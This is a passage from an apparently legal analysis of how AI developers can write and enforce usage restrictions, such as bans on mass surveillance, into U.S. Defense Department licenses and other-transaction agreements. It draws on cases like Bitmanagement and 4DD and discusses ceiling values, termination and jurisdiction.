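FlightSafety lost a similar argument five years later. As a subcontractor, it had supplied drawings for Air Force training simulators and marked them as proprietary because it had paid for the development itself. In *FlightSafety International v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2025), the Federal Circuit held that the markings were improper because the Air Force needed the drawings for operation, maintenance, installation or training. The government has unrestricted rights in such data, no matter who paid for it. The 2026 DFARS text keeps this rule, which does not cover detailed manufacturing data.

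For AI, the exception could cover installation guides and training materials for a custom system. It does not cover the model if the model counts as software, because the exception is for technical data. The license for commercial software also governs its manuals. The cases still matter to developers because neither FlightSafety's private funding nor its label overrode a right that the rules had already given the government. A usage restriction printed on a file would likewise fail if the license allowed the use.

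### When the government copies more than it paid for

*Bitmanagement* is the best-known case of the government breaking the terms of a software license. Bitmanagement, a German company, made a program for viewing 3D graphics, which the Navy wanted to use to display its bases and facilities. Between 2006 and 2012, the Navy bought 119 licenses through a reseller for about $36,500 in total.

The Navy's secure network made it difficult to tie each license to a particular computer. In emails, the Navy and the company worked out an arrangement in which the Navy could install the program widely and tracking software called Flexera would limit how many people used it at once. The Navy began installing the program in July 2013 and eventually put it on more than 429,000 computers. But each copy had two components, and Flexera did not monitor the one that ran in a web browser.

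In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit accepted a finding that the emails and the parties' conduct had created an implied license to make the copies. It then had to decide whether the tracking requirement was a covenant or a condition. A covenant is an ordinary promise inside the license, and breaking it is a breach of contract. If the requirement was a condition, the Navy had permission to copy only while it met the requirement, and copying without meeting it was copyright infringement. Courts presume that a term is a covenant unless the parties clearly intended a condition. The Federal Circuit found a condition here because only the tracking could explain why a company would let a customer make unlimited copies for free.

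Bitmanagement won on liability but recovered very little. It asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2022), the Court of Federal Claims instead based damages on what the two sides would have agreed to if they had bargained in 2013. It found that the Navy would have bought 597 licenses for individual users at $200 each and 100 for simultaneous users at $350 each, a total of $154,400. The Federal Circuit upheld that award, which was less than 0.2 percent of the claim, in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025).

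Both rulings are based on 28 U.S.C. 1498(b), which lets copyright owners sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. The statute makes this the exclusive action for the infringement, so the government can keep infringing if it pays, whereas a private infringer might face an injunction, a court order to stop. The Federal Circuit has compared the result to the government taking a compulsory license. The statute also covers contractors that infringe with the government's authorization or consent, so a developer cannot necessarily get an injunction by suing the company that operates its model for the Department.

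Much more money was at stake in *4DD Holdings*. In 2013 the Department licensed a program called TETRA to connect its medical records with those of the Department of Veterans Affairs. The license covered 64 processor cores for the main program and 50 users for a design tool, and allowed one backup copy. TETRA had a feature that could monitor copying, but it posed a risk to the government's secure networks, so the government was responsible for checking its own compliance.

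The government's lead contractor made thousands of unauthorized copies while adapting the software. When 4DD complained, the government agreed to pay about $1.7 million for 168 extra cores. During those negotiations, a government official ordered the deletion of copies at a test center the government had not acknowledged. 4DD learned of the deletion only after it sued in 2015, and the trial court ordered about $1.1 million in sanctions. The court eventually found that the government had exceeded the license by 290,334 cores and 171,421 users.

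In *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States*, decided on July 16, 2026, the Federal Circuit again approved the use of an imagined negotiation to calculate damages. 4DD had sought more than $5 billion, based on list or license prices, and the trial court had awarded $12,683,065.86. The Federal Circuit held that no law required the trial court to apply prices from a license that covered a different kind of use. But it set aside part of the award and sent the case back because the trial court had reduced 4DD's bargaining power on the grounds that the government later abandoned TETRA, which nobody could have foreseen at the time of the imagined negotiation.

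In *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026), the law firm Wiley explains that this correction could raise the award considerably, unless the other evidence supports the same figure. The judges also rejected $150,000 that the trial court had based on the Copyright Act's damages for willful infringement. Under section 1498(b), the government owes compensation but not damages meant to punish it.

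Both companies had relied on the government to monitor its own use. In *Bitmanagement*, the Navy had logs for only two of the three years, and the trial court used the higher of the two figures for the missing year. In *4DD*, the court drew inferences against the government because of the deleted copies. These were sensible ways to estimate the number of users or copies, but they would be harder to apply to a usage limit, because a log of 224 people opening a program does not show what they were trying to do with it.

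### From copies to purposes

The cases support a developer's argument that a license can bind the government. A customary term can apply even if officials did not read it, and a court can hold the government liable for use beyond what it bought. But the successful software claims involved limits on the number of copies and users, which differ in kind from a ban on a military purpose.

Copyright lets an owner control copying, adapting and distributing a program, along with a few other acts, but not the purpose for which someone uses it. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), which concerned software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a license term is copyright infringement only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights. Blizzard had prohibited automated play, but a player who broke that term did not copy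 the game in any new way. The Federal Circuit is not bound by that decision, but the government would cite it.

Suppose the Department installs a model on its own servers under a license that prohibits mass surveillance of Americans, and an office uses the model for that purpose. The developer could argue that the office copied the model each time it loaded it into memory, and that the license permitted copying only for allowed purposes. This argument would succeed only if the license made the purpose a clear condition of copying and the court accepted the connection that the Ninth Circuit found missing in *MDY*. Even then, the temporary copies might be worth very little, since the trial court in *4DD* awarded nothing for copies in computer memory.

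If the developer won, the court would probably still base compensation on what the Department would have paid for a license that allowed surveillance. That is reasonable for a company that wanted to sell more licenses, but it makes much less sense for one that would have refused to sell this license at any price. The developer would receive a fee, and the Department could continue the surveillance.

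The developer has even less protection under copyright law when it hosts the model itself. If the Department only sends prompts to the developer's servers and receives answers, it may never copy the model. Without copying there is no infringement, and section 1498(b) does not apply. The developer would have to bring a contract claim and prove the losses the breach caused. But hosting can also make a lawsuit less necessary. As Tillipman notes in Washington Technology, a company that runs the model on its own cloud and controls the classifiers can restrict what the government does in practice, as long as the contract does not let the government override the classifiers.

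## Writing the limit into an other-transaction agreement

In an OT agreement, the developer and the Department can agree on a usage restriction without checking whether a standard license allows it, but they also have to write all the terms that make the restriction work. An agency can use the same freedom to secure broad rights for itself, as Tillipman noted in Washington Technology.

The Department of Defense (2024) reports that the money it committed under these agreements grew from less than $1 billion in fiscal 2015 to more than $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023. In March 2025 the secretary of defense made the agreements the default for programs on the Department's software acquisition pathway, according to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*.

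### Who qualifies and who approves

Two statutes authorize the Department to make other-transaction agreements. The first, 10 U.S.C. 4021, covers basic, applied and advanced research. The second, 10 U.S.C. 4022, covers prototypes and follow-on production. The Department used the second for Anthropic's July 2025 agreement.

The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines "prototype" loosely enough to include "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A trial of an existing language model on intelligence reports would fit that definition. The project must also be directly relevant to making the Department's personnel more effective or improving its equipment, which is easy to show for a general-purpose model.

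At least one of these conditions must also hold:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part in the project.
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

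A company is nontraditional if, for at least a year before the solicitation, it has not worked on a defense contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. Commercial contracts are exempt from those standards, so the category includes some companies that work only for the Department of Defense, according to its *Other Transactions Guide* (2023). An AI developer that sells mainly to businesses would normally qualify.

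An agreements officer, the OT counterpart of a contracting officer, signs for the government. If the Department expects a prototype project to cost more than $100 million, including all options, the head of the contracting activity must first find in writing that an OT agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the agency's senior procurement executive must find that the agreement is essential to critical national security objectives, and the congressional defense committees must get 30 days' notice. In a few organizations, including the Defense Innovation Unit, the director makes these findings. The officials responsible for the findings may not delegate them, so a usage restriction in a large agreement may need the approval of someone who took no part in the negotiations.

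### Which laws still apply

Laws that cover only procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements do not apply to OT agreements, but other federal laws do.

| Law | Does it apply? | Effect on a usage restriction |
|---|---|---|
| FAR and DFARS contract clauses | No | No standard clause overrides the restriction, and none supplies a missing term |
| DFARS data-rights rules | No | The parties write their own license, and the Department may demand more rights than the DFARS would let it |
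| Contract Disputes Act | No | The developer has no statutory claims process and no standard duty to keep working during a dispute |
| Bayh-Dole Act, which covers inventions made with federal money | No | The parties negotiate patent rights, which rarely affect how the Department uses a model |
| Competition in Contracting Act | No, but the prototype statute requires competition as far as practicable | Competition for the prototype can allow a production award without another competition |
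| Procurement Integrity Act | Yes | It protects bid information and has no direct effect on use |
| Comptroller General's access to records | Usually, if payments exceed $5 million | Congress's auditors may examine the participants' records for three years after the final payment |
| Appropriations, security, export-control and criminal law | Yes | The parties cannot bargain these laws away |
| Supplier exclusions for national security systems | Yes | The agreement must leave the Department able to exclude suppliers on its restricted list |

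The Department of Defense tells officials to assume they may do anything that is in the government's interest and isn't prohibited by law, regulation or executive order. Under that guidance, an agreements officer could accept a ban on autonomous targeting in return for a model the Department wants. An officer who thinks Hegseth's January 2026 memo covers OT agreements would still refuse the ban. But the memo is internal policy, so the Department's leaders could allow an exception without changing any regulation.

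### Statement of work and license

According to Tillipman, Anthropic says that its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons as use cases. But omitting a use from a contract does not necessarily prohibit it. If a statement of work covers summarizing maintenance records and an office uses the model to sort Americans' location data, the office has gone beyond the listed tasks, but the Department may never have promised to stay within them. Anthropic's usage policy also contained an express prohibition, which a developer relying only on a narrow statement of work would lack.

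A drafter can preserve the limit by allowing the Department to use the model only for listed tasks and naming the prohibited uses in a separate article. That article keeps the prohibitions in place when the parties add tasks later, as they often do in prototype projects. An open-ended item in the task list, such as "other mission support as needed," weakens the limit because it covers almost anything.

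For prototypes, the Department usually encourages officials to describe a problem and let companies propose a solution, which makes broad wording likely. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency began its Global Hawk drone program in 1994 with a two-page description of the performance it wanted. That gave engineers room to make trade-offs, but a similar description of an AI project would make it hard to argue that any particular use was outside the agreement.

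The DFARS rule that favors a vendor's customary license in commercial purchases does not cover other-transaction agreements. If the agreement does not mention the usage policy on the developer's website, a court would have to infer from the other terms and the parties' conduct whether the Department had accepted it.

A developer can avoid that argument by attaching a dated copy of the policy and making the exclusion a condition in the sentence that grants the license. An officer who usually works with DFARS contracts may suggest borrowing the DFARS definition of government-purpose rights, which sound limited but allow every military use. The Department advises officers not to "merely copy" earlier OT agreements or templates, and the developer's lawyers should be just as careful with DFARS terms.

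### Order of precedence and modifications

An OT agreement has no order of precedence among its documents unless the parties write one. A restriction is safest in the main body, with a sentence giving it precedence over the statement of work, any later orders and all attachments. It is weakest in a policy attached to an agreement whose main body permits all lawful uses. If the agreement has no order of precedence, a court would try to read the documents together, and the Department could point to a task both sides later approved as evidence of what they had meant.

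The government can change an OT agreement on its own only if a clause allows it, so leaving out such a clause helps the developer keep the original terms. The Department therefore advises officials to consider reserving this right. Some of its examples are harmless, such as updating the agreements officer's name, but it also says the government may need the right "to ensure that critical requirements are met". If the Department decided that surveillance was a critical requirement, it could argue that the clause let it delete the agreement's ban on surveillance. The developer might then be left to negotiate only the price, since most of the Department's advice on unilateral changes is about compensation.

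A better clause for the developer lists the administrative changes that the Department may make alone and requires both signatures for any other change, including one to the usage article. The developer may also want the right to add prohibitions on its own when it discovers that a model can do something dangerous, but the Department is unlikely to agree unless it gets a similar power in return. The developer is better off if neither side can change the usage terms alone than if both can.

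### Disputes, suspension and termination

Because the Contract Disputes Act does not apply, the parties have to decide how to settle an alleged breach. In *Raytheon Company v. United States*, Judge Bonilla (2025) quoted the disputes article from Raytheon's OT agreement with the Missile Defense Agency for a weapon to intercept hypersonic missiles. A dispute about the agreement, including an alleged breach, "may only be raised under this Article". Raytheon had up to 180 days to give notice. After that, the article required meetings, exchanges of documents and appeals within the agency. Bonilla calculated that the process would take six months or more.

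A company can usually wait six months for a decision in a payment dispute, but in a dispute over a usage restriction, that delay could mean six more months of the prohibited use. An article like the Missile Defense Agency's would weaken the limit, especially if it also required the developer to keep supplying the model. A developer would do better with short deadlines, a decision by someone outside the program, access to a court at the end and a pause in the disputed use during the process.

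The Department will probably resist the pause, given Michael's objection to calling a vendor during an operation. It might be more willing to accept a pause that starts only after written notice, covers only the disputed use and exempts operations already under way. Such a pause could stop a surveillance program from running for months, though it would not prevent the first violation.

The developer also needs its own right to suspend or terminate if the government breaches a usage restriction. The Department advises that the agreement should cover termination by each side, but its examples of why a company might want to leave are commercial, such as a technology whose expected value no longer justifies the investment. They don't include a breach of a usage restriction, so the developer has to ask for that right. Without it, the developer would have to rely on general contract law, under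 which a serious breach by one side can excuse the other from performing. If the developer cut off access and a court later decided that the breach was minor, the developer would be the one in breach.

A developer with an express right to terminate can still owe the government something when it leaves. The Department suggests that the agreement specify what the government should receive when either side terminates, such as repayment of its investment or delivery of software and license rights. Under such a clause, a developer that left because of prohibited surveillance might have to hand over software with a license that allowed it. The termination article should therefore exclude repayment and handover when the developer leaves because the government breached the agreement.

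### Moving from prototype to production

A usage restriction in a prototype agreement may end when the agreement does. Under the U.S. Code, the Department can give participants a production award without a new competition if it selected them competitively and they successfully completed the prototype. A definition Congress added in December 2024 says production awards may "produce, sustain, or otherwise implement" a prototype's results for continued or expanded use, so the later agreement can cover uses that nobody tested.

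The Department can largely choose when and how to take this step. An official can declare a prototype successful if it met its main technical goals, satisfied the agreed measures or produced an unexpectedly good result. The official can do this for one part of the project while work on the rest continues. The production award can be another OT agreement or a FAR contract, and different defense organizations can make separate awards from the same prototype.

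The signing office and the range of users can both change between a prototype agreement and the production award that follows, as they did in one Air Force project. The Army's contracting office in New Jersey awarded the prototype agreement for software at the Air Force's air operations centers, where an early application scheduled aerial refueling. In May 2018 the Air Force made its own production award, which extended the development method and platform licenses to more of its software teams. A usage restriction in the prototype agreement would not have bound the Air Force under the new award unless the parties had included it again.

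The best place to preserve the limit is the prototype agreement, where the statute lets the parties include production terms. The agreement can include the full text of the restriction and require it in every production award, whichever office signs the award and whether or not the FAR applies. A clause that only allows production to follow leaves the usage terms open. If production moves to a FAR contract, the standard clauses and the Contract Disputes Act apply.

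A promise about a later agreement binds the government only if the official has the authority to make it. In *Big Easy Studios v. United States*, a film studio said that a NASA contracting officer had promised it a ten-year lease at a factory in Louisiana. The studio had spent more than $2.4 million on improvements. According to PubKGroup's *Courts, Boards, & GAO*, the Court of Federal Claims found that the officer had no authority to make a long-term lease and that the parties had signed only short agreements. A developer should check that the agreements officer's written authority covers the production terms. For production awards above $100 million, a more senior official must also make written findings and notify Congress.

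Even valid production terms do not oblige the Department to buy anything. Raytheon's agreement gave the Missile Defense Agency "unilateral discretion" to continue or stop at each option, and the agency stopped. The Department could likewise decline an option that contains a usage restriction and propose a new agreement without it. The developer could refuse to sign but would lose the work. The Department may also have other suppliers with finished prototypes, since it made similar awards to four AI companies in July 2025.

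Congress has also made it easier to go from a first award to production outside the prototype statute. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the Department can now make noncompetitive follow-on awards for any commercial product or service it chose through a competitive general solicitation. Previously, the product or service had to be innovative. These awards can be OT agreements, according to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026). A developer might accept weak usage terms in its first award because it expects to improve them when it competes for the larger one, but the Department may make the larger award without a competition.

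### Which court can hear a dispute

A company can sue over an OT agreement in two main ways, through a breach claim or a bid protest. A developer that wants to enforce a usage restriction needs a breach claim, which alleges that the agency broke an agreement it had signed. A bid protest challenges how an agency wrote a solicitation or chose a winner. It could help a developer that lost an award because it insisted on the restriction, but the developer would still have to show that the agency's decision was unlawful or unreasonable.

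Courts have disagreed about where companies can protest OT awards. In 2019 the Court of Federal Claims transferred SpaceX's protest to a district court because the Air Force was funding the development of commercial rockets, not buying launches. Later judges treated that case as unusual. In 2020 a district court in Arizona held that a protest over Army helicopters belonged in the Court of Federal Claims because only successful prototype participants could compete for the production contract.

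Bonilla tried to settle the question in *Raytheon*, which arose after the Missile Defense Agency continued with Northrop Grumman's design and dropped Raytheon's. He called the Court of Federal Claims the "de facto forum" for protests over defense OT agreements and proposed testing whether the agreement is meant to give the government a direct benefit in products or services. An agreement for a model that the Department will use should meet that test. *Other Transaction Authority* (Williams and Levasseur, 2025) reports that the same court used a "principal purpose" test in *Telesto Group v. United States* in June 2025. The Government Accountability Office generally considers the narrower complaint that the agency should have used a procurement contract instead.

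The difference between protests and breach claims also affects whether a company must go through the disputes article before suing. The government argued that Raytheon had to complete the agreement's internal process first. Bonilla rejected this because a company does not have to complete such a process before filing a bid protest. A developer with a breach claim probably would have to, so the ruling gives it little help.

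The Court of Federal Claims is the main forum for breach claims. The Tucker Act lets it hear money claims based on "any express or implied contract with the United States", and the Department describes OT agreements as valid contracts that either side can enforce. The boards of contract appeals hear cases under the Contract Disputes Act, so they cannot hear a claim for breach of an OT agreement.

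The leading breach case is *Spectre Corporation v. The United States* (Smith, 2017), which concerns NASA, an agency with its own OT authority. Spectre, a small company, had an agreement with NASA to develop sensors and a separate license for NASA's patents. It claimed more than $47 million, alleging that NASA had failed to deliver what it promised and had wrongly ended the license. The government relied on disclaimers in both agreements and argued that Spectre had not made the payments that would trigger NASA's duties. The court refused to dismiss the case because the facts were still in dispute.

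Morrison Foerster's *Court of Federal Claims Asserts Jurisdiction Over OTA Claim* (2017) describes this as the court's first ruling that a company could seek damages for breach of an OT agreement. The ruling has limited value as precedent because neither side disputed that the agreement was a contract. Spectre lost on summary judgment in August 2025, and the parties agreed to dismiss the appeal that December, according to the Federal Circuit's *Spectre Corp. v. United States* (2025). The Court of Federal Claims also heard the breach claims in *Big Easy*, which involved NASA agreements of the same general kind. A developer can therefore expect the court to hear a breach claim on a properly signed OT agreement, though the *Spectre* appeal ended without a ruling to settle the point.

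A usage restriction raises a further problem because the court mainly awards money. Columbia Law School's *Court of Federal Claims* (2025) explains that courts normally assume a breach of contract entitles the other side to damages. But the government could argue that a promise not to use a model for surveillance is not a promise to pay anyone. The title of Crowell & Moring's *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims* (2022) points to a solution, a "money-mandating clause" in the OT agreement. The clause could say that a breach of the usage restriction entitles the developer to damages. The drafter should also ensure that no general disclaimer elsewhere in the agreement removes that right.

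The parties cannot solve the problem by choosing another court, because a contract cannot change a federal court's jurisdiction. Where the Court of Federal Claims has exclusive jurisdiction over a contract claim, a company cannot bring that claim in a district court as a challenge to unlawful agency action, according to Jenner & Block's *Grant Terminations and Court of Federal Claims Litigation*. Dorsey & Whitney's *Contract and Grant Terminations* (2025) notes that only the United States can be a defendant in the Court of Federal Claims. A developer whose only contract is with a prime contractor would have to sue that contractor elsewhere.

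## What a ceiling value does to each side's bargaining power

A usage restriction is easier to defend if the government would lose something by breaking it. What each side stands to lose depends more on how much the government has guaranteed, ordered and obligated, and on how hard the model would be to replace, than on the contract's ceiling value. A $200 million ceiling only limits spending, and the Department can spend almost nothing and still comply with it. News reports about AI awards usually lead with the ceiling value, so they can overstate how much money both sides have at stake.

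### Ceilings, minimums, orders and obligations

These amounts are easiest to see in an indefinite-quantity contract, a type of FAR contract in which the government settles the terms at the start and then orders what it needs. An OT agreement can work similarly, but the parties have to write the arrangement themselves.

| Amount | Indefinite-quantity contract | OT agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The most the government may order | The most the Department may spend, including any options |
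| Guaranteed minimum | The least the government must order | None, unless the parties negotiate one |
| Order | A binding purchase of particular work under the base contract's terms | Whatever the parties choose, such as orders, options or modifications that add work |
| Obligated funds | Usually the minimum at first, then the price of each order | The money committed to the work agreed so far |

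Obligated funds can be far below the ceiling. On July 14, 2025, the Air Force awarded a contract worth up to $464,133,579 for maintenance at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma. The Air Force obligated $15,000, or about 0.003 percent of the ceiling, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025).

Under the standard indefinite-quantity clause, the government has to order only the minimum, but the contractor has to fill orders up to the maximum. A high ceiling can therefore commit the developer more than it commits the Department. If the usage restriction is weak, the developer might have to fill $200 million in orders for work it would rather not do. An OT agreement creates a duty to fill orders only if the parties include one.

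### The frontier AI awards of 2025

The Department's first $200 million agreement with a frontier AI developer went to OpenAI. The U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) describes it as a fixed-amount prototype OT agreement for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", with completion expected in July 2026. The Department obligated $1,999,998 at award, about 1 percent of the announced value.

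Four weeks later, it gave Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC one award each, with the same form, value and initial obligation. AIQ Phase evidently received xAI's award, because CDAO, the Department's AI office, named xAI as the fourth developer (CDAO, 2025). CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of only answering questions.

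The four ceilings totaled $800 million, but the Department initially obligated just under $8 million. It would reach $800 million only by exercising every option, which "isn't guaranteed", according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025).

A month earlier, Breaking Defense had been more optimistic. Its article *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted OpenAI's one-year schedule with other large technology contracts, which spread their money over many years and guarantee little of it. OpenAI's contract now looks much more like those others. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, still showed about $2 million obligated to OpenAI. The end date had been extended by a year, to June 2027, and the listed maximum had risen by one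 dollar.

That listed maximum was $1,999,999, not $200 million, so it apparently covered only the work already funded. The database may be incomplete; GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) called for better data on these agreements. Even so, the entry is better evidence of what the Department had committed than the headline figure.

The government can commit more money under a smaller award than under a larger one. In October 2025 US Cyber Command gave OpenAI a separate one-year agreement worth up to $3.5 million and obligated the full amount, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*.

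Breaking Defense calculated that the full $200 million was only 2 percent of OpenAI's claimed annual recurring revenue of $10 billion. The initial $2 million was 0.02 percent. A company of that size can afford to lose the award over a usage restriction, though it may care more about the production work that could follow. A small developer that hires staff in the hope of reaching the ceiling is in a much weaker bargaining position.

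### What the government owes after the minimum

*Travel Centre v. Barram* (2001) shows how little a contractor can rely on an estimate. GSA wanted a travel agency to book trips for federal employees in northern New England. It estimated about $2.5 million a year in business but guaranteed only $100 in revenue. Before Travel Centre made its final bid, GSA learned that the Maine Air National Guard and some defense units would not use the contract. Those customers accounted for more than half the expected business in Maine, but GSA did not tell the bidders.

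Travel Centre opened an office in New Hampshire, then closed it when the expected business did not arrive. An appeals board awarded the company $42,546, but the Federal Circuit reversed. Travel Centre had earned more than the guaranteed $100 from over $500,000 in sales. The judges called GSA's conduct "less than ideal" but found no breach.

The Federal Circuit applied the same rule in *Sage Acquisitions LLC v. HUD* (2024). The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had hired Sage to manage and sell foreclosed homes under three contracts, each with a $1 million minimum. Sage had to hire staff and set up offices before the work began, and HUD's estimates were far above the minimums. Once HUD had ordered the minimums, Sage could not recover for work it never received.

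In *Sage*, the company also argued that HUD had broken the contracts by issuing a six-month order instead of a twelve-month one. The judges disagreed, but added that Sage would have recovered nothing anyway because HUD had already met the minimums. The government could make the same argument to avoid paying damages to a developer after breaking a usage restriction.

The developer has a good argument that a minimum settles how much the government must buy, while a usage restriction governs what it does with the product. Tribunals have also recognized some limits on the *Travel Centre* rule. National Law Review describes a dispute over transit vouchers in which a board called the rule only "seemingly categorical". But the contract's wording could defeat the developer. Sage's contracts made the minimum "full consideration for the Government's liability under this contract". A developer should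 remove a sentence like that or exempt breaches of the usage restriction from it.

A seller can also negotiate a stronger promise, that the buyer will get everything it needs from that seller. A buyer that then diverts the work can owe lost profits. *Federal Contract Law* (Powell, 2002) describes court-reporting contracts that made GSA's schedule mandatory for agencies. When agencies bought elsewhere, the government was in breach, even though it had guaranteed no particular volume. An AI developer is unlikely to win such a promise from the Department, which has several suppliers to choose from. On May 1, 2026, the Department signed agreements with seven companies to put AI on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

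### Termination for convenience

The government can also cancel work it has already ordered. Under the FAR, an agency may terminate a contract for convenience when it decides that doing so is "in the Government's interest". A contractor that claims the termination was a breach generally has to prove bad faith or an abuse of discretion, and courts rarely find either.

When the government terminates a typical fixed-price contract, it pays for completed work, the reasonable costs of unfinished work and a reasonable profit on the work done. Under the commercial clause, it instead pays a share of the price equal to the share of the work completed, plus reasonable charges that result from the termination. In neither case does the contractor receive the profit it would have made on the rest of the contract.

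*Intl Data Products v. US* (2007) shows how little a large ceiling adds to a supplier's bargaining power. International Data Products sold computers to the Air Force under a contract with a $100,000 minimum and a $729 million maximum. After the Air Force had bought about $35 million of equipment, a larger company acquired International Data Products, which then lost the small-business status the contract required. The Air Force terminated the contract for convenience.

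The termination clause capped the total payment at the contract price. The trial court treated the minimum as that price. The Air Force had already paid far more, so the company received no termination costs. The Federal Circuit upheld that result and also held that the company still owed the warranty service and software upgrades included in the original price.

An AI developer could likewise lose all its future orders and still owe support for a model the Department has installed. The usage restriction therefore needs to survive termination too. Otherwise, the Department could argue that it may keep using a model it has paid for without observing the restriction.

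If the Department terminates an OT agreement, the developer receives only what the termination article provides. Payment under a fixed-amount agreement often depends on milestones, so the developer should have a clause that pays for work already done toward a milestone it has not yet reached.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a developer signs an agreement with a $200 million ceiling. The Department obligates $2 million at signing, which is also the guaranteed minimum. Over the next year, it obligates the price of each new order it places, bringing the total to $20 million. The two sides then disagree about whether an office has broken a ban on mass surveillance. These figures are invented, but the first two resemble the 2025 awards.

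By this point, the Department has paid $14 million for completed work and owes $1 million for work it has received. The other $5 million of orders is unfinished, and the developer has spent $1.5 million on it. The agreement uses the fixed-price termination formula, and a reasonable profit is 10 percent.

| What happens next | Developer receives or owes | Net total over the agreement |
|---|---|---|
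| The Department lets the current orders finish but places no more | Receives $6 million, but has to finish the work | $20 million |
| The Department terminates the unfinished orders for convenience | Receives $2.65 million: $1 million for completed work, $1.5 million in costs and $150,000 in profit | $16.65 million |
| The developer stops work without a right to do so, and a replacement charges $7 million for the unfinished $5 million of work | Owes $1 million: the $2 million extra cost, less the $1 million due | $13 million |

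The developer gets nothing for the $180 million the Department never ordered. The Department could even cite *Intl Data Products* to argue that it owes only the $1 million for completed work, because it has already met the minimum. The developer could reply that each order is a separate commitment with its own price, and that the case was about warranty service, not orders cancelled halfway through. It would be safer to state in the agreement that each order is a separate commitment.

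These figures also exclude damages for the alleged surveillance. The government does not breach the contract merely by stopping its orders, so the developer would have to prove a separate loss from the prohibited use.

If the developer leaves, the Department keeps the unspent $180 million and can give it to a competitor, but it loses time and access to the model. Suppose it needs six months to switch and pays both suppliers for those six months. At $20 million a year, the overlap would cost $10 million, not counting any spending on new software connections, testing or training.

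Six months is a realistic transition period for a widely used model. When Hegseth broke with Anthropic in February 2026, he required the company to keep supplying its services for up to that long. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. Such dependence gives a developer much more leverage than its obligated funds would suggest, but it also gives the government a reason to use its legal powers.

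The developer's leverage also depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can end access immediately by leaving. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot shut down or alter Claude once it is deployed on the Department's systems, and that improving it requires replacing it with a new model. If Anthropic left, the installed copy could technically keep running, but the Department would not get the next version, which would be a serious loss because it is in such a hurry to adopt new models.

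### How a restriction fades as orders accumulate

A restriction can lose much of its effect without anyone deleting it. Suppose the first order is for summarizing logistics reports and bans surveillance, but the base agreement has no such ban. A year later, an intelligence office places an order under the same agreement. The new order includes the base terms but not those of the logistics order, so the ban does not apply to it. The developer may not notice if its sales staff treat the new order as routine.

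Adding users or missions can cause the same problem. A restriction that applies to "the logistics pilot" does not clearly cover a modification that gives 50,000 more people access. A larger deployment also gives the Department a chance to ask for new terms, as the GenAI.mil talks did with Anthropic.

OpenAI secured some protection against this kind of expansion in 2026. According to Tillipman, the company said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This gives OpenAI another chance to negotiate before those agencies get access, but the new agreement could be less strict than the old one.

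An option gives the developer some protection. The government generally has to exercise it exactly as the contract states it, so it cannot extend the work and drop the usage restriction on its own. But it can refuse to exercise the option unless the developer first signs a modification removing the restriction. In the example, the developer has received orders for $20 million and could receive another $180 million. The Department can use that unspent money as an incentive at every renewal without committing any of it.

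Performance targets can weaken a technical limit in a similar way. The military wanted OpenAI to provide an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records that Biddle (2026) describes in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. If an order made payment depend on such a target, the developer might have to choose between getting paid and refusing requests under its own policy. A drafter can avoid this by excluding requests for prohibited uses from the refusal rate.

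Putting the restriction in the base agreement, with precedence over later orders, avoids most of these problems. The agreement should also say that a later document changes the restriction only if it mentions the restriction by name. A general statement that a new order "supersedes prior terms" would then leave the restriction in place.

This matters even more in a large enterprise agreement. In summer 2025, the Army announced an agreement with Palantir that combined 75 contracts and could last up to ten years, with a ceiling of $10 billion, 50 times that of each frontier AI award. Combining contracts lets one negotiation set terms that the parties would otherwise have negotiated many times, so including or omitting a restriction in the base terms could affect every order under the agreement. An outside developer whose model Palantir supplies may have no part in that negotiation.

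### When a ceiling agreement helps the developer

A ceiling agreement helps a developer most when each new order needs its consent. If an office wants to use the model for a purpose the developer objects to, the developer can decline the order without having to prove a breach, cut off existing users or wait for a court. The Department can still buy from someone else, but it cannot use the agreement to make the developer do the work.

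Small orders also limit what the developer has at risk. A company that has accepted $2 million of work can leave more easily than one that has hired staff to do $200 million of work. The developer should therefore avoid spending money to prepare for expected orders unless the Department agrees to cover those costs if the orders don't come.

A larger guaranteed minimum would make it more expensive for the Department to stop ordering. If the minimum in the example were $50 million, the Department would still have to order another $30 million of work. If it refused because of the usage restriction, it could be liable for the developer's loss on that work, but not for the full $30 million. A termination-for-convenience clause could reduce the payment, so the developer would need to negotiate the two terms together.

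The Department has good reason to resist a requirement that the developer consent to every order, because it could lose a supplier in the middle of a program. It might accept a narrower requirement that lets it reorder existing work freely but makes it get the developer's signature before adding a new group of users or a new kind of mission to the agreement.

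## Wording the limit: what the published AI agreements say

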